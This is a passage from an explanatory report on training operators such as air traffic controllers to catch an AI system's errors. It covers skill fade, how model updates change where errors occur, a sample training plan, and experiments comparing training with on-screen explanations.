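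| From the design | Narrower criteria for classifying a track as a missile; reliable identification of friendly aircraft | A second sensor to check the first; a limit on how often and how far MCAS could push the nose down |

Training was probably the easiest way to reduce the risk from the Patriot, because the crew had a minute and would have done better by waiting. For the MAX, the design mattered more. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for assuming how pilots would respond without testing them against all the alerts that a failed sensor would trigger. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to runaway MCAS in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. If a test pilot who knows the software needs that long, a paragraph in the manual won't make airline pilots fast enough.

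When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in late 2020, it required changes in all three areas. MCAS now compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, the disagreement warning works, and pilots must practise in a simulator.

### How fast skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues measured how much of a skill people lose when they don't use it. The loss was small within a day, but after more than a year it averaged about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more accuracy than speed. Supervising AI systems is mostly a matter of making accurate judgments, so it relies on the kinds of skill that fade most.

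Airline pilots show a similar pattern. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact but somewhat rusty. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures.

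Working with AI may also weaken the skills that operators need to check it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth 28% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22% of the time afterwards. The AI may not account for the whole drop, because patients or workloads may also have changed. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found a similar problem in the laboratory, where people who had used the most highly automated aid had trouble when they went back to working manually.

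The more reliable a system is, the less practice its supervisors get in spotting errors. Suppose a controller gets 50 advisories in a shift. If one in 50 is wrong, the controller encounters an error about once a shift, which gives regular practice as long as someone points out any errors the controller misses. If one in 5,000 is wrong, that falls to about once in 100 shifts, or roughly twice a year. So although a more reliable agent causes fewer problems, its supervisors need more simulator time to stay in practice.

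None of this establishes how often operators need a refresher in catching an AI system's errors. The Berlin researchers followed the effect of an early failure for two hours at most. An employer could find out by testing some operators three months after training and others after six, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

### When an update moves the errors

Training can also be out of date the day after a course if the system has changed. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a simple game in which they repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation or do the task themselves. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern, so players could learn when to trust it. Partway through, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version. Players did better if the new version's mistakes fitted the pattern they knew, but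 worse than before the update if it made mistakes in cases that the old version had handled correctly.

The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose an employer runs two versions of an air traffic agent on the same 10,000 recorded conflicts. The old version gets 9,800 right. The new one gets 9,850 right, but it fails in 98 of the cases that the old one solved. Its compatibility is 9,702 ÷ 9,800, or 99%, yet almost two-thirds of its 150 mistakes are of a kind that controllers have learned not to expect. An ideal controller who checked exactly the cases where the old version failed would have caught all 200 of its mistakes, but would miss 98 of the new version's.

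Real controllers never know a system's errors that precisely, and the participants in the experiment were online workers playing for small payments. But the example shows why an employer needs more than a single accuracy figure to judge an update. Bansal and colleagues showed that developers can reduce the problem by penalising new mistakes more heavily when they train the next version. Their tests on data about credit, crime and hospital deaths suggest that this can often make updates much more compatible in exchange for a small loss of accuracy.

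*Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* reports no standard method for deciding whether to install an update. Users often took it on "blind faith" that a new version was better, or paid for a manual comparison. Developers could describe the effects in release notes or provide training, but the paper stresses that someone also has to work out how the update affects the joint performance of the people and the system.

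Regulated fields have more formal arrangements. Under European rules for air traffic controllers, a change in the working environment first goes through a safety assessment, and controllers get "conversion training" if the assessment shows they need it. This process works well for a new radar display every few years, but would be slow for an agent that changes every month. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of December 2024 lets makers of medical AI get a set of planned changes approved in advance if they describe how they will test each change and inform users. This speeds up updates, but leaves the hospital to decide whether a notice is enough or whether nurses and doctors need practice.

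### A plan for one controller and one agent

The plan below is for an air traffic controller who will supervise the agent that missed the radio call to aircraft D. The hours and thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | Hours | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 2 | Practises accepting, changing and rejecting advice, switching the agent off, and deciding when there is time to read its reasons |
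| Tutorial | 2 | Learns how the agent plans and studies four rule cards, then predicts its advice in new cases |
| Simulator | 6 | Meets at least two failures of each function, first in light traffic and then in heavy traffic |
| Debriefing | 1 | Replays any errors that slipped through and discusses the Patriot and 737 MAX cases |
| Test | 3 | Judges 100 advisories in realistic time, ten of them wrong |

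One rule card would read, "If you change an altitude by radio and don't enter it, the agent will keep using the old one." The controller would see one conflict where using the old altitude produces a bad turn and one where it makes no difference. In the simulator, the same failure would happen again without warning, while two other pilots are calling.

To pass, the controller has to catch at least nine of the ten errors and reject no more than nine of the 90 sound advisories. With only ten errors, the test is rough. Someone who catches 95% of errors in the long run would meet the first condition about 91% of the time, but someone who catches only 70% would still meet it about 15% of the time. A test with more errors would distinguish better between these two people but take longer, so the employer could combine results from the test and later refreshers.

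The controller then has an hour in the simulator every three months, with failures that the instructor doesn't announce. Certain events trigger extra training:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An update changes the agent's advice but adds no new kind of error | A notice at the start of the shift |
| An update adds a new kind of error | A new rule card and an hour in the simulator before the controller uses the new version |
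| The controller returns after more than 30 days away | An hour in the simulator and a notice of all changes since the last shift |
| The controller approves a wrong advisory, planted or real | A debriefing within a week and a repeat of that type of failure |
| The same agent contributes to an incident elsewhere | A debriefing of the incident for everyone who uses the agent |
| The airspace or the usual traffic changes | A check of the rule cards against recorded traffic, and new cards where they no longer hold |

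For the second trigger, the employer would run both versions on recorded traffic, as in the example with 10,000 conflicts, and have an instructor sort the 98 new mistakes. If most of them involve, say, aircraft slowing down to land, one new card may cover them. If they have nothing in common, no card can describe them, and the employer should ask the developer for a more compatible version.

This only works if the employer controls when the update goes live. With 60 controllers and four simulator places, giving each controller an hour takes 15 sessions, or about a week. The old version has to keep running until the last group has finished, and the contract with the developer should require this.

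## Experiments that test training against explanation

An employer can't choose between a longer course and a better display by comparing separate experiments. The engineering students who practised with missed alarms and the students who chose between unmanned vehicles had different tasks, systems and measures of success. To compare training with explanation, researchers have to vary both in one experiment. Few have come close to doing this, and nobody seems to have done it with working operators facing a deadline.

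### What an ideal test would measure

In an ideal test, air traffic controllers or other working operators would supervise a realistic system in a simulator. Researchers would use a two-by-two design, randomly assigning the operators to get training on the system's reasons and failures, explanations on the screen, both, or neither. The system would give some wrong advice, and each decision would have a real deadline. The researchers would test everyone again after several weeks.

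The table gives invented results for such a test, as the share of the system's errors that each group catches.

| | Two minutes to decide | Ten seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 30% |
| Explanations only | 60% | 32% |
| Training only | 50% | 45% |
| Both | 75% | 50% |

With two minutes, explanations alone help more than training alone (20 points against 10). With ten seconds, training alone helps more (15 points against 2). With two minutes, explanations add 25 points for people who also get training and 20 for people who don't, so training makes explanations slightly more useful at that time limit.

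Even the groups without explanations would need to see what the system is doing, because operators can't do the task without basic facts such as how far it has progressed or how much fuel is left. Barber and colleagues met this problem when they planned their experiment with six groups. Researchers can still withhold the system's underlying workings, such as which rule led it to prohibit an action. The ideal test would therefore compare training against explanations while giving every group the same basic display, but it couldn't show how much of that display operators need.

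### Spotting fake hotel reviews

The most detailed evidence comes from a task very different from control-room work. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked online workers to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor and half from people who had only imagined a stay. A simple statistical model classified 86% of the reviews correctly.

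In each of three experiments, 480 participants judged whether reviews were fake or genuine, with 20 reviews per participant. Some participants completed a tutorial first. One version listed rules, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Another showed ten reviews and highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, in red if they suggested a fake review and in green if they suggested a genuine one. The same highlights could appear during the task as an explanation.

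| What varied | What everyone got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial or none | No help during the task | About 60% correct after a tutorial, less without one |
| Help during the task | A tutorial | About 60% correct without help, about 70% with red and green highlights |
| Tutorial or none, and how the software chose the highlights | Highlights during the task | Better with a tutorial for every kind of highlight |

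The tutorials helped only a little. Only two of the five versions did significantly better than no tutorial, on a task where guessing would score 50%. Red and green highlights added roughly another ten points. No single experiment includes all four groups of the ideal design, though together the experiments do. The last experiment is still useful because it shows that training can help people who already have an explanation in front of them.

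The highlights may have raised scores without improving understanding. A review covered in red more or less reveals the model's verdict, and people could do better just by following it. When Lai and colleagues also displayed the verdict, the rules and the model's accuracy, scores didn't rise significantly further and remained well below the 86% that participants would have got by always agreeing with the model.

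The experiments also provide little evidence about how well people catch the model's errors. The model misjudged about three in every 20 reviews, but the researchers measured accuracy across all the reviews, including those the model got right. The model had also classified all ten tutorial reviews correctly, so nobody practised on reviews it had misjudged.

Before these experiments, 16 engineering graduate students tried the task while thinking aloud. All eight who had read the rules applied some of them from memory. But four students said there were too many rules to remember, and participants wanted to look at them during the task. They had finished the tutorial only minutes earlier, so a longer gap would probably have made the rules even harder to remember.

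Of the 12 students who saw example reviews, seven mostly memorised words or matched patterns. They learned that "Chicago" suggests a fake, but none of the 12 could see why the model treated particular words as it did. According to Lai and colleagues, the word suggests a fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Someone who knows this could realise that "Chicago" doesn't suggest a fake in a review of a New York hotel that compares the two cities. People who have only memorised the word would probably repeat the model's mistake, whether they learned it from a tutorial or from red highlights on the screen.

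### Picking mushrooms

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a full two-by-two design. In a virtual mushroom hunt, an AI assistant helped 410 people decide whether each mushroom was edible or poisonous. The experiment varied whether people got explanations of the AI's judgments and whether they got an educational intervention.

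Leichtmann and colleagues found that people who received explanations performed better and had more appropriate levels of trust. The educational intervention had no detectable effect on performance, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Participants' prior knowledge of the subject or of AI made no detectable difference either.

If the groups were of equal size, each had about 205 people. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two groups, so the intervention could have had a small benefit that went undetected. A lesson short enough for an online experiment also can't replace hours of practice with a system's failures. The result is a reason to doubt short lessons, but not courses like the air traffic controller course outlined in the previous section.

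*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, an overview of the team's three mushroom studies, reports that visual explanations can make trust more appropriate and so lead to more correct decisions. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument about checkable explanations if people could compare the picture with the mushroom in front of them. A controller can make a similar comparison on the display when the reason concerns an aircraft's position, but not when it concerns a forecast. The risk in the mushroom task was also hypothetical, because participants did not have to eat any mushrooms.

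### Teaching people when to rely on a system

Other researchers have tried to teach people where an AI system is better or worse than they are, which they call onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this with online workers who answered questions about text passages with an AI's help. In each lesson, participants answered a question, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw what similar questions had in common. They then wrote down when to trust the AI.

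An algorithm chose the questions that should prevent the most mistakes when used as lessons. It assumes that people start with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they are unsure, and change it only for cases that resemble a lesson.

About half of the people who took the lessons worked out where the AI tended to fail, and they performed better than those who didn't. The lessons may not explain all of this difference, because careful people are more likely both to spot the pattern and to answer correctly without it. Still, instructors should probably tell trainees where the AI tends to fail, since about half don't work it out themselves.

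Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automatically generated rules about when to use or ignore an AI's answer. They recorded how well participants did alone and when participants chose to use the AI's answer. Software then searched for groups of similar cases in which those choices led to mistakes. A language model described each group in words and refined the description using counterexamples to produce a rule.

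The software values a rule by how much it would change the outcome:

gain = mistakes under the old habit − mistakes under the rule

Suppose people alone correctly judge 80 of 100 photographs taken on rainy nights, while the AI correctly judges 60 of the same 100. If people currently use the AI's answer every time, a rule to ignore it on rainy nights would prevent 20 mistakes. If they already ignore it on those nights, the rule would prevent none, so the software leaves it out even though it is true. This calculation quantifies the idea of model reconciliation that Miller borrowed.

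Mozannar and colleagues could teach people the same rules before the task (onboarding) or display them as recommendations during it. When people looked for traffic lights in unclear photographs, onboarding improved the combined accuracy of the person and the AI by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. On multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, onboarding had no effect, and displaying the recommendations without onboarding made people do worse.

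One possible reason is that people can see at once whether a photograph is dark or blurred but can't easily tell which group an academic question belongs to, so they may not recognise when a rule applies. The comparison is also not quite between training and explanation, because participants received recommendations on whether to use the AI's answer, not explanations of how the AI had reached it. All participants saw figures on how well people and the AI performed, so even those without onboarding knew something about the system.

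### When explanations serve as training

The two-by-two design depends on researchers being able to give people explanations without training them. This may not be possible, because Alami's 2024 dissertation found that training with real-time explanations could be as effective as traditional guided training at improving performance and helping people trust the system to the right degree. It also concluded that training reduces blind reliance on AI recommendations.

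An explanation seen in a practice session is a form of training. Suppose a controller practises with an agent that repeatedly gives "D will be above A" as its reason, and learns each time whether D was. After 20 cases, the controller knows that the agent calculates altitudes from recorded clearances, and can use that knowledge when the screen shows no reason. An instructor could have taught the same thing in a sentence. Explanations during real operation can also teach, if the operator has time to read them and later learns whether the advice was right.

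Employers could therefore use one explanation function for both purposes, and they might also need fewer instructors if Alami's result holds for their operators. But "as effective" could mean only that the experiment found no significant difference between the two methods, which doesn't show that they are equally good. An experiment with few participants can miss even a large difference.

Learning from explanations also makes experiments harder to interpret. Researchers often save money by testing the same people with and without explanations. People who see the explanations first carry what they have learned into the half without them, so the explanations look less useful than they were. This may have happened in the driving experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

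Researchers can separate the two effects by taking the explanation away after practice and checking whether people keep their advantage. If they do, they have learned something rather than depending on the explanation. *CoAX* (2026) describes such an experiment with 335 online participants. One group never saw explanations. In each of two sessions, the others practised on ten cases with one of two kinds of explanation, got feedback, and then took tests both with and without explanations.

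No participant in that experiment first saw explanations during a test, as an operator would if they got a new display without training. The experiment also asked participants to predict the AI's answer, not to decide whether that answer was correct. A controller may be able to predict that an agent will recommend a right turn and still not notice that the turn is unsafe.

Just after completing a tutorial on the explanation interface, 165 of 500 people failed simple questions about it, and the researchers excluded them from the experiment. This suggests that employers shouldn't assume operators will understand a new explanation display without practice, although some of the paid online workers may have read carelessly.

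### Two projects on displaced transparency

Two projects aimed to develop Miller's proposed approach and could have tested his predictions. In one, REFLECT (Robust Ecosystem and Framework for LifECycle Transparency), the team planned a set of tools for stages of a system's life from design and training to mission planning and debriefing. People and planning software would describe goals and methods in the same way at every stage, so that an operator who had discussed a plan beforehand would need less information while carrying it out. The team promised to demonstrate the benefits.

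The other project is MAD-HATR, which produced Barber and colleagues' lifecycle design for defence against small drones. SoarTech, the company running the project, promised to build working prototypes in the next phase and assess their benefits in simulation. Neither project seems to have published results from such a test. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared training with explanations during operation for people under time pressure. *CoAX* comes closest in design, but it concerns how well people understand explanations.

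### How the experiments compare with the ideal

The table scores each experiment against the ideal test.

| Experiment | Working operators | Varied both training and explanation | Counted the system's errors | Deadline or test weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, hotel reviews | No | Only across separate experiments | Not separately | None described |
| Leichtmann and colleagues, mushrooms | No | Yes | Measured appropriate trust | None mentioned |
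| Mozannar and colleagues, text passages | No | Training only | Taught where they occur | None described |
| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights and academic questions | No | Training, and advice on when to use the AI | Taught where they occur | None described |
| Alami, training methods | Not in the abstract | Compared two kinds of training | Measured reliance and trust | None in the abstract |
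| *CoAX*, predicting the AI | No | Partly | No | None described |

In the hotel and mushroom experiments, people benefited more from on-screen help than from a short lesson beforehand. The experiments favoured explanations in some ways, because participants had one task and no apparent need to hurry, while the training had to fit into a single online session. A controller with months of practice and ten seconds to respond is in almost the opposite position. The experiments also favoured training, because people took the test soon after the lesson, when they had had little time to forget it, and the system didn't change in between. Nobody knows which of these biases was stronger, so the experiments can't show whether training or explanation works better for operators under time pressure.

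Researchers have used most of the methods a better test would need. Alami and colleagues varied workload in a simulated drone control station, Swaroop and colleagues used a timer, and Bahner and colleagues planted failures in both practice and testing. Combining these methods in one experiment would take many operators. Suppose the share of errors that operators catch varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training raises this share by 10 points, researchers would need about 125 operators. To detect that explanations raise it by 10 points more for trained operators than for untrained ones, they would need about 500, because they would be comparing two uncertain differences.

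Westin and colleagues tested 34 controllers. The employer in the previous section has 60, which would be enough to detect a benefit of about 14 points from training, but not an interaction between training and explanations unless it was very large. Several air traffic control centres that use the same agent could pool their results if they agreed to use the same planted errors and deadlines in their regular simulator sessions.
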